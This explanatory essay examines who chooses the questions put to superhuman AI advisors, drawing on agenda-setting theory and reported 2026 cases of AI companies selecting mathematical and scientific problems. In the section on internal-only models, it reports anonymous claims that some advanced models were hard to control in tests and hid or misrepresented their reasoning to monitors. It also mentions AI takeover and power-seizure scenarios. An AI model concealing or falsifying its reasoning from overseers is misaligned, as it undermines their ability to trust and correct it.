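# The power to choose the first questions put to superhuman AI

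## What it means to choose the questions

Whoever directs the first AI systems that advise better than any human expert will decide what to ask them, in what order, and when to stop asking. That choice is a different form of power from owning such a system or having permission to use it.

Suppose a national government receives the first such system, with enough computing power for one large inquiry at a time, and puts a five-member board in charge of it. Four requests arrive in the first week. The defence ministry wants a plan for disabling a rival's submarine fleet. The trade ministry wants a strategy for capturing the world market in batteries. A safety institute wants a method for making the next, stronger AI system do what people intend, and the health ministry wants a programme to end tuberculosis. Each inquiry would take about a month. Even if all four answers were correct, the country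 would look different in a year depending on which one came first.

### The advisor and the people around it

The system in this example is a superhuman AI advisor, meaning that its analysis and advice are better than those of the best human experts across most fields. The board is its director, which means it decides what to ask and when to stop asking. The cabinet is the decision-maker, which will act on the answers. One person can fill both roles, as a president would by typing in every question alone. The director has power over the decision-maker if the roles are separate, and over everyone else the decision affects if one person fills both.

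Before long, the board could probably ask all four questions. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimated that the cost of running AI at a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year while the computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold, so the number of systems at work could grow 25-fold a year. On those figures, a queue for machine time would not last. But ministers would read, check and act on the answers at much the same speed as before, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect human brains and institutional schedules to keep limiting the quality of big decisions. The board would then be rationing the cabinet's attention instead of machine time.

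The simplest advisor to think about is an oracle, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for an AI that only answers questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines the oracle as a way of keeping a very powerful system safe, since it would act on the world only through its answers. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom contrasts the oracle with a "genie", which carries out one high-level command and then waits for another, and a "sovereign", which pursues long-range objectives on its own. The guide says he also warns that people could misuse an oracle that works as intended, and that each type of system could more or less do the work of the others. A director who cannot order a genie to build a weapon can ask an oracle for the blueprints. So limiting a system to answers does little to limit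 the consequences, and the human part of the work is almost entirely choosing the questions.

Whoever chooses the questions sets almost the whole agenda. The guide quotes an old objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that even an oracle needs goals to decide how to think, because it has to plan what to learn and pick one answer from an enormous number of possible ones. If he is right, no director controls the agenda completely. When the board asks about submarines, the system decides which smaller questions to pursue to reach an answer.

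### Access, computing power and character

Three other kinds of control sit close to the director's, and one company or ministry could easily hold all of them at once.

Access is permission to use the advisor or see its answers. The health minister might have the right to read every report and still never see one about tuberculosis if nobody asks the advisor about it. If access includes the right to ask questions, the minister becomes a second director.

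The advisor runs on computing power, so the owner of the data centre can halve the board's ration or switch the machines off. That makes the board's choice harder but doesn't determine which request it chooses.

An AI's character is how it behaves no matter who is asking. The developer shapes it partly through a model specification, a written description of how the AI should behave, including what it should refuse or volunteer. Depending on its character, an AI advisor might decline to plan an attack on submarines, or might point out, unasked, that tuberculosis looks more urgent. The developer sets the character in advance for every user, while the director chooses the questions case by case.

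MacAskill and Moorhouse treat access and character as separate things that people can influence early, and they also want data centres and the chip supply chain spread across democratic countries. They come closest to discussing the choice of questions when they suggest that "developing well-scoped questions" now would help people get the most out of AI as its abilities arrive, but the benefit they describe is speed. Who gets to scope the questions, and for whose benefit, is a political matter, and writing from sixty years ago is a better guide to it.

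### Agenda-setting power

Agenda-setting power is the power to influence outcomes by deciding which questions or options people consider, and in what order. American political scientists developed the idea while arguing about how to tell who has power. In a 1961 book on New Haven, Robert Dahl examined decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and political nominations, and tallied who had proposed the winning options, who had vetoed other people's, and who had lost. Lukes (1974), in *Power*, calls this the one-dimensional view, because it finds power only where people openly disagree and someone prevails. In the imaginary cabinet, Dahl's tally would include the ministers who won the argument over the submarine plan but leave out the board, because it never casts a vote.

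Schattschneider (1957), in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, told the American Political Science Association that "the definition of alternatives is the supreme instrument of power". Schattschneider (1960) explains the mechanism most clearly in *The Displacement of Conflicts*, which describes a fixed electorate with a line drawn through it. The line determines who is on whose side, and so who has the majority. If it is drawn along a different issue, some allies become opponents, although the electorate is the same. People cannot fight along every line at once, so conflicts compete, and a dominant one pushes many others out of view. In the cabinet, a question about submarines might unite the defence and trade ministers against a finance minister who objects to the cost, while a question about tuberculosis might unite trade and finance against health. The board's choice of question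 therefore partly determines which ministers form the majority.

Schattschneider's analysis applies only partly, though. He also held that calling something an issue does not make it one, because others have to join the battle. The board could obtain a superb tuberculosis programme and the cabinet could still ignore it. In the 1957 address, he also presents his analysis as a way of looking at politics that he says nobody can prove. It shows an observer where to look for a director's power, but not how much power there is.

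In 1962, Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz used the point to attack Dahl's method directly. They argued that power has a second face, in which one group can prevail by keeping another group's complaint from coming up. Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, called this nondecision-making, which means limiting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. It differs from deciding to do nothing because the matter never comes up for decision. Their example is Springdale, a small town whose school administrators had real grievances. Rural values prevailed there, non-professionals held most of the leading posts, and the town traditionally settled everything by unanimous vote, so the administrators kept their grievances to themselves and nobody had to rule against them.

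A director could easily get this effect. If the board puts health requests at the bottom of the queue twice, the health ministry may stop sending them, and the board's records will contain no refusal. Critics said that nobody can study an event that did not happen. Bachrach and Baratz replied that an investigator can still find the hidden grievance and the rules and habits that keep it hidden. A later critique, *Nondecisions and Power* (1975), argued that their term covers two different things, covert control and a general bias in the system. The distinction matters here because an audit might catch board members who quietly discard a request, but it may find no one at fault if the request form has boxes only for defence and trade.

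Lukes thought Bachrach and Baratz had not gone far enough, because they recognized power only where people had a grievance, spoken or unspoken. He argued that the most effective use of power prevents grievances from forming by shaping what people perceive and want. A director could probably do this only slowly and in part. A cabinet that spends a year reading excellent analyses of military threats, and nothing comparable on disease, may come to care more about military threats. But ministers have other sources, and the board controls the topics of the answers but not their slant, unless it also controls the system's character.

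Lukes's account also raises the question of whether rational persuasion is a form of power, which matters particularly for truthful advisors. Lukes was inclined to say yes, because the persuader causes someone to think what they otherwise would not, but also no, because that person freely accepts the reasons. He saw no way to resolve this. The "no" looks weaker than usual in the director's case, because although the cabinet freely accepts the reasons it hears, it had no chance to weigh the reasons that an unasked question would have brought out.

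Lukes's view faces a standing objection because it relies on "real" interests that people may fail to recognise. Nelson Polsby, one of Dahl's allies, had protested that an analyst could use that idea to dismiss any disagreement as false consciousness. Lukes answered that people identify their own real interests when they choose under conditions of relative autonomy. A country with one superhuman advisor and one board might have trouble providing those conditions.

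How much of this power a director has in practice depends on how expensive or slow it would be for a decision-maker to get a comparable answer elsewhere. The board's refusal to look into tuberculosis is a nuisance if an allied government will lend the cabinet its own advisor for an afternoon, but it may be final if the best alternative is a panel of human experts reporting in two years.

### Selecting, ordering, stopping and using

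Selection is the part of a director's power that outsiders would notice first, because rejecting a request disappoints someone. Selecting a question includes choosing its wording. "How can we disable the fleet?" and "How can we make the fleet less of a threat?" are both questions about submarines, but only the second invites an answer about treaties.

The order of the questions matters even if the board intends to ask them all. If the submarine plan comes first, the defence ministry may have placed contracts and alarmed the rival by the time the safety method is ready. The cabinet would then be reading about safety when an arms race had already begun. In formal models of voting agendas, order alone can change the result.

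The choice to stop asking questions is harder to notice. Suppose the board asks whether the plan would disable the fleet and learns that it would. If it stops at that welcome answer instead of asking what the rival would do over the following year, the cabinet gets a true statement but only half of what it needs. A director rarely has to defend stopping, because every inquiry has to end somewhere and the budget is always a respectable reason.

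Then somebody has to turn the answers into plans. A superhuman advisor might produce thousands of pages on batteries, and whoever drafts the cabinet paper decides which findings go into the recommendations and which go into an annex. The board's own staff may do the drafting, since they are the people who have read the material. Bachrach and Baratz saw something similar in ordinary government. Lukes quotes a passage from their later book on how a demand for change can be stopped before anyone voices it, before it reaches the people who decide, or while officials are carrying out the decision. A director who also drafts plans is involved in all of those stages.

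### Would an aligned superintelligence make the order unimportant?

MacAskill and Moorhouse set out, and then answer, a general argument that the choice of first questions matters little. The argument depends on alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. If the first superintelligence, an AI far smarter than humans, is catastrophically misaligned, it takes over, and any earlier question about batteries is irrelevant. If it is aligned, people can use it to solve their other problems. On this argument, the alignment question is the only one worth preparing for now, so the imaginary board should ask the safety institute's question first and not agonise over the rest.

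MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some problems can be left until AI is more capable. For example, paying chemists to search for drug candidates by hand today achieves little if AI will soon search far faster. But they argue that other problems can't be postponed.

Some challenges arrive before AI is strong enough to help with them. MacAskill and Moorhouse's main example is a group that uses AI of intermediate ability to take complete control of a country or an AI company. Later systems would be strong enough to help restore the balance, but the same group would control them. They expect this danger to come earlier than an AI takeover, because AI systems can take over more easily with willing human partners who already hold some power. The danger would fall roughly in the period that the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra calls crunch time, when AI greatly speeds up AI research but is not yet beyond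 human control.

Some opportunities also close early. Governments are setting norms on autonomous weapons now. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027, and noted that the last significant one had barely changed in nearly 60 years. Treaties and new institutions can take years to negotiate, however good the advice, and rivals may agree to share power only while neither knows who will win. These are cases of path dependence, the tendency of early steps to change which later steps are possible or attractive. Path dependence is called lock-in when it makes changing course later very difficult or impossible.

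Rapid progress makes both problems worse. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. To illustrate the pace, they imagine the twentieth century running ten times faster, with the Cuban Missile Crisis lasting 31 hours. At that pace, a board that spent a month on batteries would delay its other questions by the equivalent of ten months.

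This reply is based on plausible cases, not measurements. It also depends on a long enough gap between the first advisor that could help someone seize power and the later one that could help prevent it. If the gap were two weeks, few opportunities would expire in that time, and the sceptic would be mostly right, except about irreversible acts.

But regardless of timing, the sceptic's claim that people can use an aligned system to solve their other problems leaves open which people can do so. An aligned advisor pursues what its developers or users intend. If the board intends to ask about submarines and batteries, a perfectly aligned system will help it with those, and tuberculosis will wait until someone with access brings it up. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect different actors to use superintelligence for different ends, some cooperative, some selfish and some harmful. The sceptic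 could answer that a good enough advisor would raise tuberculosis without being asked. It might, if its developer had given it that sort of character and the board were willing to listen.

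## Who decides what the strongest AI systems work on

The closest real counterparts to the imaginary board are people at a handful of AI companies. Their systems are not yet fully superhuman. Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm*, published by the news site Axios in late November, that the unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI did not yet far surpass human intellect in virtually every field. But during 2026 such models solved mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve for generations, and someone had to decide which problems they would try.

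Most of what outsiders know about those decisions comes from results that the companies chose to announce. When a company announces a proof, it gives the date, often the cost, and occasionally the prompt. It normally discloses nothing when it asks a model about a competitor's prices or how to train the next model more cheaply. Mathematics is therefore useful for studying how a company picks a question, but it is a poor guide to what the company's models mostly work on.

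### From the shareholders to the prompt

On paper, decisions start with whoever can appoint and dismiss the board. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (Fortune, 2026) describes the arrangements that became public when Anthropic filed to sell shares on 26 October 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a single share carries 50.1% of the vote, and the seven co-founders hold that share through a joint company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but they would keep the vote after doing so. They lose it only if fewer than three of them remain in the joint company for 90 days.

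This matters if owners and managers would choose different questions. *Frontier models, transparency and trust* (Hammersley, 2026) reports that Anthropic's head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, said a new drug discovery programme will focus on "neglected" diseases. Shareholders who would rather see Claude, the company's AI, work on more profitable diseases can complain or sell their shares, but they can't outvote the founders or replace most of the board.

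Voting power gives only indirect control over what an AI system is asked. The board can replace the chief executive, who can replace a research lead, who can take a researcher off a project. An outsider can tell from these powers who could stop an inquiry, but not who starts one. It is unclear whether Anthropic's trustees or directors hear about particular research questions in advance, or how much computing power a researcher there can use before a manager has to approve it.

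### How OpenAI chose Navier–Stokes

OpenAI has published more about the middle of the chain. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a fairly detailed history of one choice. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft. Nobody knew whether a flow that starts smoothly could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute named this one of seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered a million dollars for a solution.

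OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August 2026. On 1 September its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems. Encouraged by these and by the model's test results, they set it to work on all the open Millennium problems, a few other high-impact problems and some "easier" ones. The model ran as many agents, which could exchange messages within a group, read a stored copy of the internet and run code. Some groups received versions of the Navier–Stokes problem that required a proof that smooth flows stay smooth, and others received versions that required a disproof.

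One of the easier questions concerned the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, a fluid's internal friction. Nearly 100 agents settled it in about 50 hours. OpenAI then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems, and gave them the Euler result to build on. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of around 10,000 agents found a proof that smooth flows can break down.

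By OpenAI's figures, about 43% of the 300 billion tokens (word fragments) that the agents wrote on all the problems were for Navier–Stokes. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was one of the open Millennium problems competing for those agents. A mathematician at another company proved it 11 weeks later. Machine time may be getting cheaper every year, as MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated, but OpenAI still had to ration it among the hardest problems.

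OpenAI wrote "we" throughout this history and did not name the person who launched the effort or the person who moved the agents. Staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to gather the most useful insights from each group, and then wrote new prompts from them. An AI system therefore helped decide which ideas the other agents would pursue, which fits Yudkowsky's objection that no director controls the agenda completely.

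OpenAI had picked problems differently earlier in the year. In May its model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI said that the result came out of a broader test and that nobody had targeted the system at that problem in particular. In the summer, staff selected ten problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, reported that each cost under $2,000, and noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

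On 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI released results from the same internal model that had settled Navier–Stokes. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 722 papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that OpenAI had put to the model. According to OpenAI, the papers fully solve 63% of the 372 and solve special cases of another 27%. The average result used as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, a cost that Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at $100 to $1,000. Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026).

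At that price, choosing the questions gives a company less power than it did, because the company can try most of the well-known problems in a field. But this probably holds only for problems that can be solved with a few hours of work. One of the most striking results in the release was a partial step towards the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI said it had not come from the standard procedure. Leech and colleagues take this to mean that it needed far more computing. Someone also had to compile the list of 4,000, and OpenAI did not say in its announcement who did or what they left off.

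### One researcher and a model

At Anthropic, the person directing the work is easier to identify. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who has worked there since 2024, announced in July 2026 that he had used Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old open problem in algebra. On 20 November he released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with an unreleased "research" version of Claude, according to Mills. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". One employee therefore seems to have directed most of the inquiry, though it is unclear whose approval he needed for the computing time.

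A university mathematician with the same plan would have had to try it on a weaker, public model. Hammersley argues that unreleased models give researchers at the companies that build them a significant advantage. He also notes that private laboratories have led research before, citing Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company. AI companies may have a broader reach. Bell Labs had experts in particular subjects, while whoever directs a general AI system can switch it from number theory to cryptography in an afternoon.

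Anthropic set a model to work on cryptography in July, as described in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The target was HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Digital signatures let a computer check who sent a message or a piece of software. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, 2026).

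Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack exposed no users, and finding the flaw before standardisation was arguably a public service. The same 60 hours spent on a scheme that already protected bank transfers could have had very different effects, without costing whoever chose the target any more. Willison quotes one of the project's prompts, which called for "proper research to find genuinely hard findings". The prompt sets a level of difficulty but doesn't name a target, so it doesn't show who picked HAWK.

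Even less is known about who chose OpenAI's latest problem. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, 2026) reports that an internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in six papers dated 4 December 2026. The papers construct four-dimensional shapes that match an ordinary sphere continuously but not smoothly. The model has received the credit, and it is unclear who, if anyone, chose the conjecture for it.

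### Disputes over who asked

People close to the work sometimes disagree about where a question came from. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted into a gene-editing tool. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, 2026) then reported an objection from Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen. Mestre called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

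*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (New York Times, 2026) reports Anthropic's reply that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not read them. If that is right, the Copenhagen chats were not the source, but it would still be unclear how far Anthropic's biologists steered the agents. A biologist might have told the agents to look at this family of enzymes, or the agents might have chosen it themselves. The enzyme would be the same either way, so an outsider would need the prompts and a log of what the agents did with them to find out who directed the search.

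The Navier–Stokes proof set off a similar argument. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematics professor at New York University, had worked on related problems for almost a year, using Claude and Codex. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes Buckmaster's account of asking OpenAI when it had sent its first prompt. Buckmaster wrote that, after some delay, the two sides agreed that OpenAI had sent it only after information about the pair's work had reached the company. He also alleged that OpenAI had adopted the pair's method. Scientific American reported that Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, denied this at a press briefing and said the model had solved the Euler problem independently by totally different means.

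OpenAI confirms that a rumour prompted the effort, and that it later traced the rumour to Alpöge and Buckmaster. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, though it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. Even by OpenAI's account, the rumour was valuable, because someone who hears that a famous problem has been solved learns that it is worth assigning 10,000 agents to, which is most of what a director needs to know. A rival's employee and a university professor therefore helped set the company's priorities without meaning to.

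### What the mathematicians asked for

About a week after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration against what they called a "severe misalignment" between the technology industry and their field (Howlett, 2026, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*). OpenAI then approached several mathematicians about forming an external advisory board. They and the company agreed to set up an independent group instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its nine unpaid members include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and the physicist Edward Witten. Hairer (2026) wrote in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that, apart from confidentiality requirements, members had signed nothing that limited their public statements.

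OpenAI disclosed in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that by 21 September its model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems, and that the company was discussing internally how to inform the field. The advisers responded on 29 September with *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). It opened with a request to all AI companies that went well beyond the question of release, "we ask them to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models". The group's immediate complaint was that the wider scientific community has no access to those models.

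AGMAI's broader concern was human understanding. Mathematicians expect a paper's authors to understand the argument, to have checked it, and to defend it in seminars. A person can now prompt a model and receive a proof without being able to do any of this. The group held that the mathematical community should direct how human understanding of such results develops, even when a company has produced them, and that the companies should help pay for that work.

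The request to stop probably has less support than the rest of the document. AGMAI received over 600 replies to a survey, and a clear plurality backed AGMAI's recommendations, but the survey asked how companies should release results they already had. There is also a reasonable case for continuing. OpenAI argues that the world needs to know how fast AI is progressing, and if companies stopped testing their best models on hard mathematics, they and everyone else would know less about those models.

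AGMAI asked the companies, if they did carry on, to publish the prompts, time and estimated cost behind each result, and to document how AI came to be used on each problem. For large releases, it also asked them to document how they had chosen the problems and how many comparable ones the model had failed to solve. Those records would resolve most of the questions left open by the Navier–Stokes and CRISPR disputes.

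OpenAI's October release came a week later and met some of these requests. OpenAI credited the group's advice, published statistics on attempted problems, and promised to fund workshops on understanding the results. But Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of the 372 problems. OpenAI also in effect declined the request to stop, writing that it was important to keep evaluating its internal models on mathematics and other sciences to speed up the development of tools for scientists. AGMAI could not insist, since it has no decision-making power at any company.

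The Association for Human Mathematics, or AHM (2026), criticized the release, writing that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done", and urged colleagues to stop working with OpenAI. Hofer (2026), in *Who Will Lead Mathematical AI?*, thinks that withdrawal would make things worse. He worries that institutions will invite mathematicians in only at the end, to check proofs and curate data, when "the questions, goals, and standards will have been chosen elsewhere". Hofer seems right about how withdrawal would do harm, because a boycott removes the people most likely to object to a bad list of problems and leaves the list in place. But AGMAI took part and did not get its first priority either.

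### If the strongest models stay inside

Outsiders get to choose questions for a company's models mainly through public release. Once a model is on sale, a number theorist in Nairobi or a health ministry can ask it a question without persuading anyone at the company that the question matters. The company no longer chooses the questions, though it still controls the price, which questions the model refuses, and when the model is released.

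That route may narrow. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, and reported that many employees no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be released safely. The sources said these models are difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that some of the most advanced have hidden their reasoning or written misleading versions of it for the people monitoring them. Staff have reportedly discussed keeping future models for internal use only, and some question whether to train new ones at all. The sources are anonymous, so it is hard to tell how common these views are.

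Neither company has adopted internal-only use as a general policy. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow releases. In October, the company wrote that it was working towards releasing the model behind its mathematical results. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility also covers its own use of models.

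A company that refused to sell a dangerous model but kept using it would control what the model worked on, even if the employees who wanted to hold it back did not want that power. Its staff could go on asking the model about mathematics, drugs or how to build a better AI, and everyone else would depend on them to ask. Each improvement the company kept to itself would put outsiders at a greater disadvantage. A health ministry might pay a few dollars for an answer from last year's public model, but to get the best available answer it would have to persuade someone at the company to ask.

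Mills describes a compromise that some people favour, in which the most capable systems stay inside the companies and outsiders get access through products for business, science, mathematics and other fields. This would allow more questions, but only in fields where a company had chosen to build a product. Rivalry also helps, since OpenAI could not take the Riemann hypothesis off Anthropic's list when it moved its own agents to Navier–Stokes. But two companies that compete for the same customers and headlines may well neglect the same questions.

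### A public list for comparison

The US government has published its own list, the National Science and Technology Challenges, whose themes include energy, nuclear science, national security and health. The Genesis Mission organises its work around these challenges. President Trump launched the mission by executive order in November 2025 to double American scientific productivity within a decade by using AI. The Department of Energy leads it, and Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, is its director.

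By 24 November 2026, the Genesis Mission's list of challenges had grown from 26 to 33, with 20 federal agencies taking part, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). The mission had started 297 research projects across 369 institutions. One project aims to speed up the design, licensing and construction of nuclear plants, and another aims to simulate up to a billion scenarios for the electricity grid in a day.

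The list influences what people research as well as what AI systems work on. In March the department offered $293 million for work on 21 of the challenges and received more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. The DOE Office of Science's *Genesis Mission Graduate Fellowship Pilot*, a doctoral programme, requires every fellowship to support research related to the challenges. A student whose subject isn't on the list has a good reason to switch, without the department ever having to reject the original idea. This is close to what Bachrach and Baratz meant by a nondecision, even though the whole agenda is public.

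Publishing the agenda lets outsiders challenge it. Japan joined the mission "on condition that AI for math be included as a priority area", according to notes from a National Academies meeting cited by Hofer. The report is second-hand, but if it is accurate, a foreign government read the agenda, saw a gap and bargained to fill it. Outsiders can also question what the list displaces. In an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting other research funds to Genesis.

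The public did not necessarily choose the Genesis Mission's published agenda, and the government does not own all the computers that will be used to carry it out. The Department of Energy counts $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing resources from the mission's partners. If those partners include AI companies that keep their strongest models for internal use, researchers could have a grant to work on a question from the national list and still have to use a weaker model.

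## How the choice of questions steers decisions even when every answer is true

The mathematical results that AI companies announced in 2026 were correct, but mathematicians still objected to how the companies had chosen the problems. A cabinet that depends on one board's AI advisor could have a similar complaint about decisions on war or public health. The board could steer those decisions without giving a false answer, either by controlling which plans are worked out in detail or by choosing when to stop looking for evidence. Economists and political scientists have built simple models of both methods that indicate roughly how large the effect can be and what reduces it.

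### One plan or nothing

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) examines local votes on public spending. A committee or public agency, called the agenda setter, proposes a budget, and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level that the setter does not control, such as last year's budget or zero. The setter knows what the voters want and would like to spend as much as possible. Romer and Rosenthal had in mind officials like school superintendents, who may sincerely believe that more spending on schools is good for the community.

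Suppose the fallback is 20 and each voter judges a budget by its distance from their ideal amount. The median voter, with half the electorate on either side, wants to spend 50. The setter proposes 80. For the median voter, that is 30 too much and the fallback is 30 too little, so the two are equally bad, and Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter votes yes. Everyone who wants to spend more than 50 also votes yes, and the budget just passes. A proposal of 81 would fail. Two candidates competing for the same voters would both promise 50, but here the setter doesn't offer that option.

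Suppose the country in the imaginary cabinet example spends 20 billion a year on defences against submarines, and the minister whose position is in the middle would like to spend 50 billion. Only the board can ask the advisor to work out a new plan in enough detail to carry out. It asks for the best plan that costs 80 billion, and the advisor produces an excellent one. The cabinet accepts it, since the alternative is to stay at 20 billion. Nobody has lied or hidden a document, but the cabinet had no 50 billion plan to consider because the board never asked for one.

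The cabinet could tell its own staff to cut the plan down to 50, but that would work only for some plans. A tuberculosis programme could probably start in fewer districts. But a plan for disabling a fleet might depend on sensors across the whole of a strait, and then carrying out five-eighths of the plan would achieve much less than five-eighths of the result. The director's power over options is greatest when outsiders can't safely alter the plans, which may often be the case with plans from a superhuman advisor.

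The fallback matters as much as the voters' opinions. With the median voter still at 50, a fallback of 40 lets the setter get only 60, while a fallback of zero lets it get 100. If the fallback is 50 or more, the setter can't get any increase. Romer and Rosenthal prove a more general version without the assumption about distances, and write, "The worse the status quo, the greater this threat". A director therefore gains from an emergency. If a rival's new weapons made the present defences useless, the board could get the same cabinet to approve a far more expensive plan, even if no minister had changed their mind about the ideal amount to spend.

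In one of Romer and Rosenthal's examples, a highway department wants to replace an old bridge in a community of three voters. If the old bridge is bad enough, the department can win approval for a new one so expensive that all three voters would have preferred something cheaper. Romer and Rosenthal also criticised proposals, popular in the 1970s, to make government agencies justify their budgets from zero every few years. The threat of a zero budget for something essential would strengthen an agency that controls which budgets are proposed. This suggests that a cabinet benefits from having a decent plan drafted by human experts, even if nobody uses it. If the experts' plan costs 40, for example, the board can't get more than 60.

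Romer and Rosenthal proposed testing the model in Oregon, where the amount that a school district could raise without a vote depended on a base going back to 1916. If they were right, districts with a generous base would now spend less than otherwise similar districts with a low one. Rosenthal (2012) acknowledged in *The Setter Model* that the model "puts enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". It has one vote, no uncertainty and no competing proposals. If a second board could offer the cabinet a plan for 55, that plan would easily defeat the plan for 80.

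### The order of the votes

Romer and Rosenthal also saw an advantage in having a setter, because a controlled agenda always produces a decision. Open majority voting may never settle on one. Suppose three ministers must choose one project to fund. Defence ranks submarines first, then batteries, then tuberculosis. Trade prefers batteries, then tuberculosis, then submarines. Health prefers tuberculosis, then submarines, then batteries. Submarines beat batteries, batteries beat tuberculosis, and tuberculosis beats submarines, each by two votes to one.

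If the cabinet votes on two projects and then puts the winner against the third, the project left out of the first vote wins. A chair who wants the tuberculosis programme only has to schedule it last. Ministers who think ahead can spoil that plan. The defence minister would see that if submarines win the first round, they will lose to the tuberculosis programme, which Defence likes least, and would vote for batteries instead. Batteries would then win both rounds. But a chair who expects this can still choose the winner, because each of the three possible orders still produces a different one.

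*No Way Out* (Anesi and Yu, 2025) restates the classical result that a vote is immune to this kind of manipulation if and only if one option would beat each of the others in a straight majority vote. The paper then shows that this immunity removes a risk for interest groups. In its model, a committee chooses a policy repeatedly and learns from each one it tries. An interest group that gets its favourite policy adopted even once, by whatever means, can't lose by it later if nobody can change the outcome by rearranging the agenda. If the agenda does matter, the same success can backfire because it changes what the committee learns. A cabinet whose board couldn't steer its decisions would therefore still have to worry about lobbyists.

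An option that would beat every other one head to head can also lose if voters don't think ahead. Suppose five ministers are considering drones, mines or a treaty. Two favour drones, two favour mines, and all four have the treaty as their second choice. The fifth favours the treaty. The treaty would beat either drones or mines by three votes to two. But if the board first asks whether the cabinet wants a military solution, the four ministers whose favourite is military say yes, and the treaty is eliminated. If the board first asks the cabinet to choose between drones and mines, and then puts the winner against the treaty, the treaty wins.

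*A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine, 1978) describes a real choice of this type. Plott and Levine belonged to a large flying club that would meet once to choose its fleet of aircraft by majority vote. Earlier discussions had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, and members disagreed strongly about those. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda. Three hundred fleets make nearly 45,000 pairs, too many to compare in one meeting, so someone had to break the choice into a few manageable questions. From this case and from laboratory experiments, they concluded that controlling the agenda alone can be enough to control a group's decision "within a range of circumstances", though they did not yet know how wide that range was.

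A setter who can keep making proposals may be even more powerful. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a setter who tailors each proposal to whatever the previous vote left in place. The voters think ahead, and the setter cannot make binding promises about future proposals. She still gets her favourite outcome in every equilibrium, meaning every combination of strategies that nobody would gain by abandoning, wherever policy starts. The result holds only for some kinds of preferences, but it typically holds when there are many ways to make a majority better off, as in dividing money among several groups. Further proposals would not help the setter in the submarine example, because once a budget of 80 has passed, no majority would vote for more.

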